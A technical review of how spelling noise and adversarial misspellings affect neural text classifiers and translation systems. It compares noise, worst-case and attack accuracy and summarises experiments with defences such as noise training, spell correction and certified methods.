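# Text classifiers under synthetic and natural noise, and what benchmark attacks say about defences in use

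## Noise, attacks and defences: what is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. It might label film reviews as positive or negative, comments as toxic or acceptable, or e-mails as spam or legitimate. Most classifiers in the research literature are neural networks. Developers train them on correctly labelled texts, then count how many labels they get right on texts kept out of training.

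The texts used to test classifiers are mostly well spelled. The text that reaches a classifier in use often isn't, because people hit the wrong key, language learners misspell, scanning software confuses letters, and some writers respell a word on purpose to get past a filter. Accuracy drops in each case, sometimes because of a change that a human reader barely notices. Researchers have proposed many defences and mostly score them against a handful of published attack algorithms, which search for a small change that flips the label. It is not obvious from such a score how a defence will handle ordinary typos or a commenter who writes "republikan", partly because papers use "robustness" for several different quantities.

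### How one letter becomes several tokens

Most neural classifiers process text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as individual letters. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, and the network holds one learned list of numbers for each. Common words have their own token, while the tokeniser builds rarer words from pieces, so the method is called subword tokenisation. Many of the experiments on noise use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its tokeniser, WordPiece, splits the text at spaces, takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of each word, and repeats this on the rest of the word.

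Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show how WordPiece splits a line from a film review: "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". The twelve words give thirteen tokens because "communicates" splits into "communicate" and "s", which does no harm. Kumar and his co-authors then replaced four letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. "Nature" became "natuee", which WordPiece split into "nat", "ue" and "e". "Rather" became "rathee", which it split into "rat" and "hee", so the network receives the numbers for "rat" where the reviewer meant "rather". "And" became "abd", which is in the vocabulary, so it stayed a single token but the wrong one. In total, the four changes raised the line's count from thirteen tokens to seventeen.

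Newer language models have the same weakness. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token and the typo "youneg" is two. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), Tao, Friedland and Kong measured the effect on five families of tokeniser. Changing one character disturbed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word disturbed only 1.0 to 1.7. They also gave four models the same training and then replaced a tenth of the characters in the test sentences. A model with one token per character kept 70% of its clean score on a sentence-similarity task, while three subword models kept 49–55%. *TokSuite* (2025) adds that tokenisers which keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more fragile than those that use smaller pieces, since a typo can break a whole-word token into several pieces. But when Tao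 and co-authors compared edits that disturbed the same number of tokens, changing a word shifted the model's internal representation about three times as far as changing a character, so token counts don't fully explain the effect of an edit.

### Four sources of altered text

Synthetic noise is generated by a rule or a program. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, turned "noise" into "nosie" by swapping two letters and into "noide" by replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key. A far more elaborate program, in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), imitates typing habits on the keyboard layouts of different languages. People judged its output for realism, but the noise is still synthetic because no person made the errors.

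Natural noise consists of errors that people make by accident: a slip of the thumb, a word the writer never learned to spell.

People deliberately respell words to disguise them. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted more than 600,000 respellings from text that people had written online, including "republikan" and "dirrrty". Many sound like the original word when read aloud, so readers can recover the meaning.

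The last source is an attack that queries the classifier. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which a classifier labels positive. Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" makes the label negative. The paper's attack tries permitted one-letter edits until the label flips. If none works, it keeps the edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most and tries every edit on the remaining words. Other attacks replace whole words, and the best known is TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

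A misspelling such as "beuatiful" could come from an attack or from a hurried typist, and the string alone does not show which. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) notes more generally that any synthetic error could plausibly occur naturally. The difference is that an attack keeps a misspelling because the classifier fails on it, whereas a typist's errors have nothing to do with the classifier.

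Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) show in *Adv-BERT* how much a typo's effect depends on which word contains it. Their BERT classifier correctly labelled 92.9% of clean film-review sentences, 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word, and 69.0% with one typo in the word that most influenced the output. The 86.1% is probably too low for a truly random typo, because their published procedure tries several typos on the chosen word and keeps the most damaging. Kumar and his co-authors placed their errors at random to model the average case rather than the worst one.

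### Injected natural noise

Testing on real errors is difficult because someone has to collect misspelled text and supply the correct answers for it. Belinkov and Bisk instead collected errors from Wikipedia edit histories and learners' essays, and built a table of the recorded misspellings of each word. They then replaced every word in clean test text that had an entry in the table, choosing at random where there were several misspellings. The result is injected natural noise, which Sperduti and Moreo call "hybrid". They reserve "natural" for errors left in the text where someone made them.

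The misspellings are real, but their placement and density are artificial. A word that writers misspell once in a thousand uses is now misspelled every time, and an error from a Czech learner's essay appears in the transcript of a public lecture. Belinkov and Bisk's table had misspellings for 41% of the words in the French test text, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech.

People make far fewer errors than that. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, give error rates for collections of text that annotators had corrected by hand:

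| Writers | Share of tokens with an error |
|---|---|
| Native English students | 4.7% |
| Learners of English (three collections) | 6.6–11.7% |
| Czech web discussions | 15.6% |
| Learners of Czech, essays | 22.1% |

The injected Czech text had more than twice the error density of learners' essays, even though the essays' rates also include punctuation and word-order errors. The share of misspelled words in the essays is therefore lower than these rates.

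Density looks like the more serious of the two distortions. Náplava and his co-authors found that performance fell roughly in line with the share of altered tokens, and that the mix of error types mattered much less. They criticise earlier tests for setting the amount of noise arbitrarily. Their own program also generates synthetic noise, but it keeps the amount realistic by making errors at rates estimated from the corrected texts.

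### Clean, noise and worst-case accuracy

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for a text and $y$ for its correct label. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

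Noise accuracy depends on a noise process $Q$, which gives each altered version $x'$ of a text some probability:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{noise}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]$$

Worst-case accuracy involves no probabilities over alterations. It depends on a perturbation set $A(x)$, the collection of all versions of $x$ that count as permitted:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{worst}}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\min_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]$$

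The minimum equals 1 only if the classifier is right on every member of the set, so a text counts as a failure if even one misspelling among thousands fools the classifier. Pruthi and his co-authors use this definition, and so does *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020), but their sets are very different. Pruthi's attacks make one or two edits per sentence, only to the inner letters of words with at least four letters. The set in *Robust Encodings* allows a typo in every word at once. If each word of a ten-word sentence had twenty possible typos, such a set would hold $21^{10}$ texts, about 17 trillion.

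Nobody can run a classifier on all of those, so researchers usually run an attack $a$ that picks one member $a(x)$ of the set after a limited search:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{attack}}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y]$$

Many papers, including Le's, instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes the classifier to misclassify. If texts that were misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. For example, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 80% has 18% accuracy under attack.

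### Which number bounds which

Take a single text and suppose that every version the noise process can produce lies inside $A(x)$. Noise accuracy on this text is an average of zeros and ones over members of $A(x)$, and an average cannot be smaller than the smallest value in the set. Averaging over all texts preserves the inequality:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{noise}}(Q) \;\ge\; \mathrm{acc}_{\text{worst}}(A) \qquad \text{if } Q \text{ stays inside } A$$

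The same step works for an attack because $a(x)$ is also in the set. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Jones and colleagues call this bound "possibly loose", since the search may have missed a failure. Pruthi and his co-authors acknowledge that their own greedy search may miss failures.

Worst-case accuracy is therefore no higher than either noise accuracy or accuracy under attack, and either of those two can be higher than the other. If worst-case accuracy is provably at least 50%, then noise accuracy is at least 50% for every noise process inside the set, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. If a classifier scores 60% under an attack, its worst-case accuracy is at most 60%, but this gives no lower bound on its noise accuracy.

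This example uses five invented film reviews. For each review $x$, the set $A(x)$ contains the review itself and nine copies with one typo each. The noise process picks one of these ten texts at random, while the attack tries only three of the nine altered copies. There are two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and $g$ was trained on the output of this same attack.

| Review | Versions of ten that $f$ gets wrong | Versions of ten that $g$ gets wrong | Result of the attack, on either classifier |
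|---|---|---|---|
| a warm and funny film | 0 | 6 | finds no failure |
| the plot never moves | 1 | 6 | finds no failure |
| beautiful to look at | 2 | 2 | flips the label |
| dull from start to finish | 0 | 6 | finds no failure |
| not as bad as feared | 10 | 10 | wrong before the attack |

Both classifiers have a clean accuracy of 80% and an accuracy under attack of 60%. The noise accuracy of $f$ is the average of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 1 and 0, which is 74%. For $g$ it is the average of 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, which is 40%, well below its accuracy under attack. Worst-case accuracy is 40% for $f$, because it classifies every version of two of the five reviews correctly, and zero for $g$.

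The example of $g$ is somewhat unrealistic because it depends on an attack that searches poorly. A thorough search over the same ten texts would be unlikely to miss six failures. The worry is more serious when the attack makes a different kind of change from the noise, as with TextFooler, which never introduces typos no matter how long it runs.

A guarantee covers only the texts in $A(x)$. If noise produces a text outside this set with probability $\delta$, the guarantee implies only that $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{noise}} \ge \mathrm{acc}_{\text{worst}} - \delta$, since the classifier might fail on every text outside the set. And $\delta$ can be large. In *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), 37,370 volunteers copied text on their phones with an uncorrected error rate of 2.3%. If that is a rate per character and errors are independent, about two thirds of 100-character messages contain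 more than one error, so a guarantee for one edit would not apply to them.

### Three families of defence

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts most defences against attacks into three families, and roughly the same division works for defences against noise. Training on altered text adds copies of the training texts with changes that are either random (noise training) or found by an attack on the model (adversarial training). A normaliser, such as a spelling corrector, restores altered words to their standard form before the classifier receives them. Guaranteed methods constrain the classifier or its input so that developers can prove, for a known share of texts, that nothing in the perturbation set changes the label.

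Normalisers and training on altered text usually come without a proof of robustness. Their developers can report noise accuracy only for the noise they have, and accuracy under attack only for the attacks they ran. For any other noise or attack, they depend on the defence generalising.

Methods with guarantees do provide a lower bound on accuracy, often for all texts within a given Levenshtein distance of the original. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits, so a guarantee at distance 1 does not cover "beuatiful". *CERT-ED* (2024) proves such a guarantee for a smoothed classifier, which pools its predictions over many randomly altered copies of the text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher,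 2025) verified only 38.80% accuracy at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2 on AG-News, a standard set of news items sorted by topic. Accuracy under noise within those distances may well be much higher, since these are lower bounds. But at the phone-typing error rate, about 67% of 100-character texts would fall outside distance 1 and about 40% outside distance 2. Subtracting those shares from the verified accuracies gives negative numbers, so neither guarantee implies anything about accuracy at that level of noise.

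## Machine translation: the experiment that compared synthetic and natural noise

Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems, not text classifiers, but their experiment is still the best place to start on synthetic and natural noise. They trained a system on each kind of noise and tested it on all the others, including errors that people had made. They concluded that training on synthetic noise does not prepare a system for natural noise. Two years later, a group at Facebook asked nearly the same question, using nearly the same data, and concluded that it does. Both results are probably right, and the reasons matter for classifiers too.

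Both papers tested small networks from 2017 to 2019, so their scores don't describe translation software in 2026. The scores are in BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in a human translation of the same text.

### Systems trained on clean text

Belinkov and Bisk translated transcripts of TED talks from French, German and Czech into English, using three systems that process words differently. Nematus splits words into subword tokens, while char2char works on single letters throughout. charCNN keeps words as units but computes each word's list of numbers from its letters. It slides 1,000 learned filters, each six characters wide, along the word and keeps each filter's strongest response. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN themselves and used already trained versions of the other two. For French they had only charCNN.

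They generated four kinds of synthetic noise:

- Swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside every word of at least four letters.
- Mid shuffles all the letters of a word except the first and last.
- Rand shuffles the whole word.
- Key replaces one letter in each word with a neighbour on the keyboard.

The natural noise was the injected kind described earlier. The French errors came from Wikipedia edits, the Czech ones from learners' essays, and the German ones from both kinds of source. Belinkov and Bisk had misspellings for 65,156 French words, 6,036 Czech words and 1,344 German words.

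charCNN scored 42.54 on clean French text, but only 10.52 on Swap, 8.26 on Key, 1.71 on Rand and 17.42 on natural noise. Scores fell in the other languages too. In German, the three systems scored between 29.97 and 34.79 on clean text and between 10.68 and 14.02 on natural noise. The two character-based systems failed along with the subword one, so bad tokenisation can't be the whole problem. In charCNN, for instance, one wrong letter changes every six-character window that contains it.

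The French score was 17.42 with natural errors and 8.26 with keyboard slips (Key), but this doesn't establish which kind of error is worse, because Belinkov and Bisk did not equalise the amounts. Key altered a letter in every word, while the natural errors altered 41% of the words.

They also tried the obvious remedy. They ran the misspelled texts through Google's spell-checkers, accepted the first suggestion for every detected mistake, and gave the result to Google Translate:

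| Source language | Clean text | Natural errors | Natural errors, spell-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The spell-checker recovered about a third of the lost points in German and less than a fifth in French, but slightly lowered the score in Czech. Belinkov and Bisk noticed that the Czech checker often offered a long list of possible inflected forms, and the first one frequently seems to have been wrong. Many of the French errors were wrong homophones or verb endings. These are often correctly spelled words, so a spell-checker has little to detect.

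### Training on one noise and testing on another

For the main experiment Belinkov and Bisk replaced charCNN's training text with a noisy copy of itself, one fixed copy for each kind of noise. For mixtures they drew one of the noise types at random for each sentence. These are the German results, leaving out Mid and two of the mixtures:

| Noise in training | Clean test | Swap | Rand | Key | Natural |
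|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Rand | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Key | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Rand + Key | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Rand + Key + Natural | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

The damage nearly disappears when the training noise matches the test noise. A model trained on Key scores 33.28 on Key, against 6.40 without noise training. Training on one kind of noise helps little with other kinds, except that training on Rand also restores performance on Swap, because a swap is a mild case of a shuffle. Training on Swap does not help with Rand, where the model scores 2.19.

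The filters of charCNN hint at how this works. After training on Rand, the weights within each filter were close to uniform, so a filter roughly averaged the letters it covered and their order stopped mattering. Averaging works well for shuffled letters but doesn't help when a letter is wrong. Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that represents each word as the average of its letters, so that letter order has no effect. Its German score was 27.53 on scrambled text, the same as on clean text, but only 3.34 on Key and 9.41 on natural noise.

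The scores on natural noise are the ones that matter for use. The German model trained on Rand and Key together scored 31.58 and 31.23 on those two noises, but only 15.59 on natural noise. The model trained without noise scored 14.02, so training on synthetic noise added about a point and a half. The same mixture raised the natural-noise score by 1.29 points in French and lowered it by 1.48 in Czech. Adding natural errors to the mixture raised the German score to 31.60. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that only models trained on natural noise can reasonably translate it.

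To find out why, they went through about 40 of the German errors by hand. They attributed 34% to the sound of the language, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", where the missing letter doesn't change the pronunciation. Another 32% were omitted letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and inserted ones. None of their four synthetic noises removes a letter, so they had trained the model on edits people seldom make, without the omissions people often make. Forty errors is a small sample, but the mismatch is clear even if the exact percentages are off.

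### Did the model learn natural noise or a list?

The scores of 34.59 and 31.60 are weaker evidence for training on real errors than they seem, because the training and test misspellings came from the same table. For German, this table had 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, or about 3,400 misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk used them to replace 37% of the 4 million words in the training text. Each misspelling therefore occurred more than 400 times in training on average, so a model can learn "Trozdem" as another German word.

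Belinkov and Bisk were aware of the overlap. They checked that the noise did not reduce the share of test words missing from the training text, and found this share about the same for natural noise as for clean text. But one would also expect this if the misspellings had become ordinary vocabulary. Training on natural noise lowered the model's clean score from 34.79 to 25.79, far more than any synthetic noise did, which also suggests they had. Every word in the table was always misspelled in training, so the model had no examples of the correct spellings of some very common words.

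A fair test would train on some misspellings and test on others. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues at Facebook (2019) split their collection of natural typos in two, trained on one part and tested on the other. The model behaved much like one trained without noise. They give no figures, and they suggest that the collection may have had too little variety for a model to learn anything general. Still, the result undercuts the idea that real errors are automatically the best training material. Belinkov and Bisk had shown that a model can learn a given list of misspellings, which is useful when those misspellings recur but not much help with new ones.

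### A different mixture of synthetic edits

Karpukhin and his co-authors used natural errors only for testing, as held-out noise, a kind of noise not used in training. They again tested on TED talks in the same three languages, injecting errors from Wikipedia and Czech essays. Their translation system was a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most later language models, with a letter-based input stage much like charCNN's.

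For noise training, their program left each word of the training text unchanged with probability 60%. It deleted a random letter, inserted one, substituted one or swapped two neighbouring letters, each with probability 10%. It drew new errors on every pass through the data, so the same sentence had different typos each time.

When every word with a natural error on record was replaced by one, this raised BLEU from 12.49 to 23.34 in German, from 11.48 to 19.43 in French and from 16.64 to 18.91 in Czech. These gains recovered half of the points lost to the errors in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text rose or fell by less than a point.

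So synthetic noise did help with natural noise after all. The German comparison between the two papers is close, since natural errors altered about 40% of the words in both. Belinkov and Bisk gained 1.57 points with Rand and Key, and Karpukhin's group gained 10.85. To see which edits were responsible, Karpukhin and colleagues trained further German models with a single type of edit, and others with three of the four:

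| Type of edit | BLEU with this edit alone | BLEU with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

The score is 12.49 with no training noise and 23.34 with all four edits. Deletion raises it the most, by a wide margin. Without deletion, the other three edits together do no better than insertion alone. Adding swaps to the other three edits improves the score by almost nothing.

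The table also nearly replicates Belinkov and Bisk's result. Their Swap noise is a swap and their Key noise is a kind of substitution, the two least useful edits here. Substitution alone lowers the score by half a point and swapping alone raises it by a point and a half, effects about as small as Belinkov and Bisk found. Someone who had tried only these two edits, one at a time, would have concluded, as they did, that synthetic noise doesn't transfer.

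The single-edit runs altered 10% of the words in training and the full mixture altered 40%, so part of the difference between them may come from the amount of noise. That can't explain the differences among the runs with three edits, where dropping deletion lowered the score by 8.38 points and dropping swaps lowered it by only 0.27. The two papers also differ in other ways, and nobody has separated their effects. Belinkov and Bisk altered nearly every word they could and kept the errors fixed, whereas Karpukhin's group left most words intact and kept changing the errors. The two groups also used different networks.

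Karpukhin and his co-authors conjecture that deletion matters so much because deletions and insertions shift the distances between letters, which forces the filters to tolerate letters in unexpected places. They also counted how many of the natural errors a single edit of one of their four types could produce, and their figures add up to 66% of the errors in German, 55% in Czech and 36% in French. German has the most overlap and the largest recovery, as expected, but Czech recovered less than French despite having more overlap. Most of the Czech single-edit errors are substitutions, and learners of Czech confuse particular letters, such as "z" with "s" or "k" with "g". A program that picks a random letter will rarely produce these pairs. Overlap in the type of edit is therefore only a rough guide to whether training will transfer.

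### At realistic amounts of noise

Most of the numbers so far come from text in which a quarter to a half of the words are misspelled. Karpukhin's group also injected fewer errors. The version of the paper that Karpukhin and colleagues released in February 2019 has the fullest set of German results, including a row that the published version leaves out:

| Chance of trying to insert an error | Words actually misspelled | Clean training | Noise training | Gain |
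|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| 6.25% | 2.44% | 32.73 | 32.95 | +0.22 |
| 25% | 9.72% | 27.93 | 31.32 | +3.39 |
| 100% | 39.36% | 12.49 | 23.34 | +10.85 |

The second column is lower than the first because most German words have no recorded misspelling. The headline gain of nearly eleven points is in the last row. With one word in forty misspelled, the gain is only 0.22 points, which could be due to chance variation in training. At a similar setting, Czech lost 0.12 points and French gained 1.15.

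Training on noise slightly reduces performance on clean text, so it helps only above some level of noise. Linear interpolation between the first two German rows puts this threshold at about 2% of words, and the Czech figures give a similar result. Náplava and colleagues found thresholds of up to 5% of words across translation, grammatical tagging and named-entity recognition.

Real text can be above or below the break-even point, depending on who wrote it. Essays by native English students have errors in 4.7% of tokens, which is near that point. Essays by learners of German are far above it, at 16.8% in the collection that Náplava and his co-authors used. Phone messages may be too. If 2.3% of characters are wrong, as the typing study cited earlier suggests, and the errors are independent, then about 11% of five-letter words contain one. Depending on the row, a developer could quote a gain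 of ten points or no gain from the same experiment, but only the row that matches the expected text is relevant.

### Reddit comments and what counts as natural

Many translation researchers study naturally noisy text using MTNT, a collection of Reddit comments with professional translations. To find noisy comments, Michel and Neubig (2018) kept English and French comments only if they contained a word absent from a large collection of standard text and had a low probability under a language model trained on such text. A system that scored 33.52 when translating English news into French scored 21.77 on the comments.

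Karpukhin's noise training did not help with this text. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Karpukhin and his co-authors call the result preliminary because they did not search through other kinds of noise, but they had reasons to expect it.

One is the density of spelling errors, which Michel and Neubig counted at 2.18 per 100 English words in the comments. That is ten times the rate in one of their news collections, but slightly below the level at which the German gain was 0.22, so the spelling errors alone gave little reason to expect a large gain.

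The other reason is that the comments are hard to translate mostly because of things other than misspelling. Michel and Neubig list "tbh" for "to be honest", "wanna", emojis, masked swear words, dialect, switches between languages, and Reddit's own vocabulary, such as "upvote" and "sub". Karpukhin's group point to "catho", the French short form of "catholique", which drops five letters, so a program that deletes one letter at a time won't produce it. A system needs to learn such forms as whole words. When Michel and Neubig continued training their system on other Reddit comments, its score rose from 21.77 to 29.73, although it still translated the very noisy sentences badly.

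Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, report better results on the same comments. They imitated the mix of noise in MTNT by adding or dropping letters and inserting swear words, emoticons and stray function words. Used alone, this noise lowered their French-to-English score from 14.42 to 13.53. It helped only in combination with about 20,000 real training sentences from MTNT, which gave 25.05 with the noise and 23.74 without it. Without further training on those sentences, their largest gain, to 20.49, came from translating clean French sentences into English and back with two translation systems, then using the garbled results as training text. But both systems had been trained on MTNT, so the noise already reflected the style of the comments. This is a sensible way to prepare for Reddit, but it does not show that noise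 designed without Reddit data would work there.

The best evidence for transfer to naturally noisy text comes from Náplava and his co-authors, who collected 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into an online translation service, with a hand-corrected version of each. Comparing scores on the two versions shows how much the errors harm translation, which cannot be measured with MTNT. A system trained on clean text scored 50.9 on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals. Noise training raised the second figure to 47.0, recovering about half of the loss, and lowered the first only to 50.5. Their noise program adds typos, drops accents, and alters capitals, endings, punctuation and word order, all at the realistic rates mentioned earlier. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from this realism, because they did not try Karpukhin's simple recipe on the same sentences.

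These results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. Synthetic noise helps with natural misspellings if it includes the errors people make, above all missing and extra letters, and if the text has enough misspellings for the benefit to outweigh the harm. It doesn't teach a system slang. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, still called it an open question whether training on synthetic noise helps with natural errors, and cited contradictory results. Much of the contradiction arises because researchers use "natural noise" for both a misspelled word in a lecture transcript and the whole language of an internet forum.

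### What changed with larger translation models

Peters and Martins studied whether later translation models were still as fragile to noise as earlier ones. They compared OPUS, a set of small models each trained for a single language pair, with three large models: NLLB, a translation model for 202 languages, and the language models TowerInstruct and GPT-3.5. They measured translation quality with COMET, a learned metric, and estimated how many points each model would lose if every word had a typo.

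The four models scored within 1.5 points of one another on clean German-to-English text. With a keyboard typo in every word, the estimated loss was 64 points for OPUS, 29 for TowerInstruct, 20 for NLLB and 9 for GPT-3.5. Techniques aimed specifically at noise don't explain the differences among the open models, because their developers used none. Size doesn't fully explain the differences either, since two multilingual models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters behaved quite differently, and one of them lost nearly as much as OPUS.

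Spelling correction also lost much of its value. In English-to-French translation with at least half the words altered, a neural corrector raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points, but correction slightly harmed GPT-3.5. On the Reddit comments, correcting the text first lowered every model's score by at least a point. Those models are now old, and the next section covers how current models handle typos in classification.

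### From translation to classification

The size of these losses does not carry over to classifiers, and no formula converts lost BLEU points into lost accuracy. A translator has to render every word, so each misspelling can damage part of the output. A classifier produces only one label, and it may still label a review with six misspelled words correctly if the word "wonderful" is intact. But if the decisive word is misspelled, the classifier may mislabel the whole text, where a translator would lose a few words. Náplava and his co-authors found large differences in sensitivity even among tasks on the same kind of noisy text. Finding the dictionary form of each word suffered most, since the system has to reproduce every letter correctly, while some tasks needed only an approximate understanding.

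The pattern of transfer from one kind of noise to another may well carry over to classifiers, because any system has to interpret a respelled word before using it. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, tested this on grammatical tagging, which is closer to classification than translation is because the system gives each word a label such as "plural noun". Noise cut accuracy from about 95% to about 80%, and training on noisy text brought it back above 90%. Training on swapped letters improved accuracy on scrambled words by about 10% but made it slightly worse on replaced letters. Training on replaced letters helped with all three kinds of noise. Transfer again depended on the direction, much as in the German table.

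Heigold and his co-authors concluded that a mismatch in the type of error between training and test can do more harm than a mismatch in the amount. Náplava's group, as reported earlier, found that the amount matters far more than the type. The two groups asked different questions. Náplava's group measured how much a system trained on clean text loses, which depends mainly on the number of errors. Heigold's group tested which training noise helps. In their German tagging experiment, it made little difference whether the program replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the training characters, as long as it replaced some.

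Belinkov and Bisk's program chose errors without checking whether the translation system failed on them, so their experiment did not test attacks, although they call the noisy texts "adversarial examples" and the method "adversarial training". In this report's terms, the method is noise training, and the scores correspond to noise accuracy, not to worst-case accuracy.

The amount of training data could also reverse the choice of defence. In the experiments of Náplava and colleagues, noise training beat a separate grammar corrector for translation, which had a great deal of training data. The corrector did better for tagging and name recognition, which had much less. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that a system with few examples has trouble learning the task and the errors at the same time. Many text classifiers also have little training data, with a few thousand labelled texts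 rather than millions of sentence pairs.

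## Typing and recognition errors in classifiers, from BERT to current language models

The *Adv-BERT* experiment mentioned earlier, in which a single typo could cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 69.0%, also covered sentences with up to ten typos. Most kinds of typo were synthetic, but the program also inserted common human misspellings from a Wikipedia list, which is injected natural noise. To rank the words by influence, Sun and colleagues calculated the gradient of the classifier's error for each token, which measures how much the error would change if the token's numbers changed slightly. They then placed the typos in the words with the largest gradients, in the words with the smallest, or in random words:

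| Typos per sentence | Most influential words | Least influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

One typo in an important word lowers accuracy by 24 points, compared with 9 points for ten typos in unimportant words. The first column levels off at 53% because the program keeps returning to words it has already misspelled.

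Accuracy in the last column falls to 39.3%, which is too low for ordinary noise. The task has two labels, so a classifier that had lost all useful information would still be right about half the time. This supports the earlier suspicion that the program chose the words at random but not the typos.

Sun and his co-authors also compared types of typo and found that hitting a neighbouring key did the most damage and inserting a letter the least. They suggest that an inserted letter often leaves most of the word's tokens intact, as in "applee", whereas a wrong key can produce an unusual string such as "9wn". The most harmful typos are not necessarily the most useful in training, where Karpukhin's group found that deletions helped most.

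People are less likely to notice the typos that most harm the classifier. Ten volunteers had three seconds to spot a typo in each of 100 sentences. With five typos per sentence, they noticed something wrong in about 41 sentences if the typos were in the least influential words, but in only 19 if they were in the most influential. One reason is that the least influential words are often very common, so "ut's a charming and often affecting journey" looks odd at once, though BERT labels it correctly. With a single typo, the counts were much closer, at 20 and 16.

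Question answering suffered far more than sentiment classification. The system had to find the answer to a question in a passage, and the typos were in the question. One typo in a random word reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 35.6%, and even a typo in the least influential word reduced it to 41.8%. Questions are short and have few redundant words, which probably explains part of the difference.

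### Misspellings compared with other everyday noise

In *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021) of Amazon compared misspellings with five other kinds of variation in user input. Their task was intent classification, in which a program decides what a user wants, such as booking a flight or playing a song. They trained BERT on two standard sets of requests, ATIS for air travel and Snips for a home voice assistant.

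The misspellings in the tests were injected natural noise, made by a program that replaced 15% of the words with errors from a public collection of human misspellings. Another program put every letter in capitals. For the other four kinds of noise, trained annotators rewrote between about 100 and 225 requests per set, for example by changing "book a flight" to "reserve a flight". The annotators wrote these variants on instruction, not while using a system.

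As a defence, Krone and colleagues added synthetic versions of each kind of noise to the training data, with a separate model for each kind. These are the losses in intent accuracy on the noisy tests and the gains from the added training data, in percentage points:

| Change to the test text | ATIS loss | ATIS gain | Snips loss | Snips gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 25.7 | 25.0 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
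| Synonyms | 39.3 | 32.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Abbreviations | 9.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Paraphrases | 6.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Misspellings | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.9 | −1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

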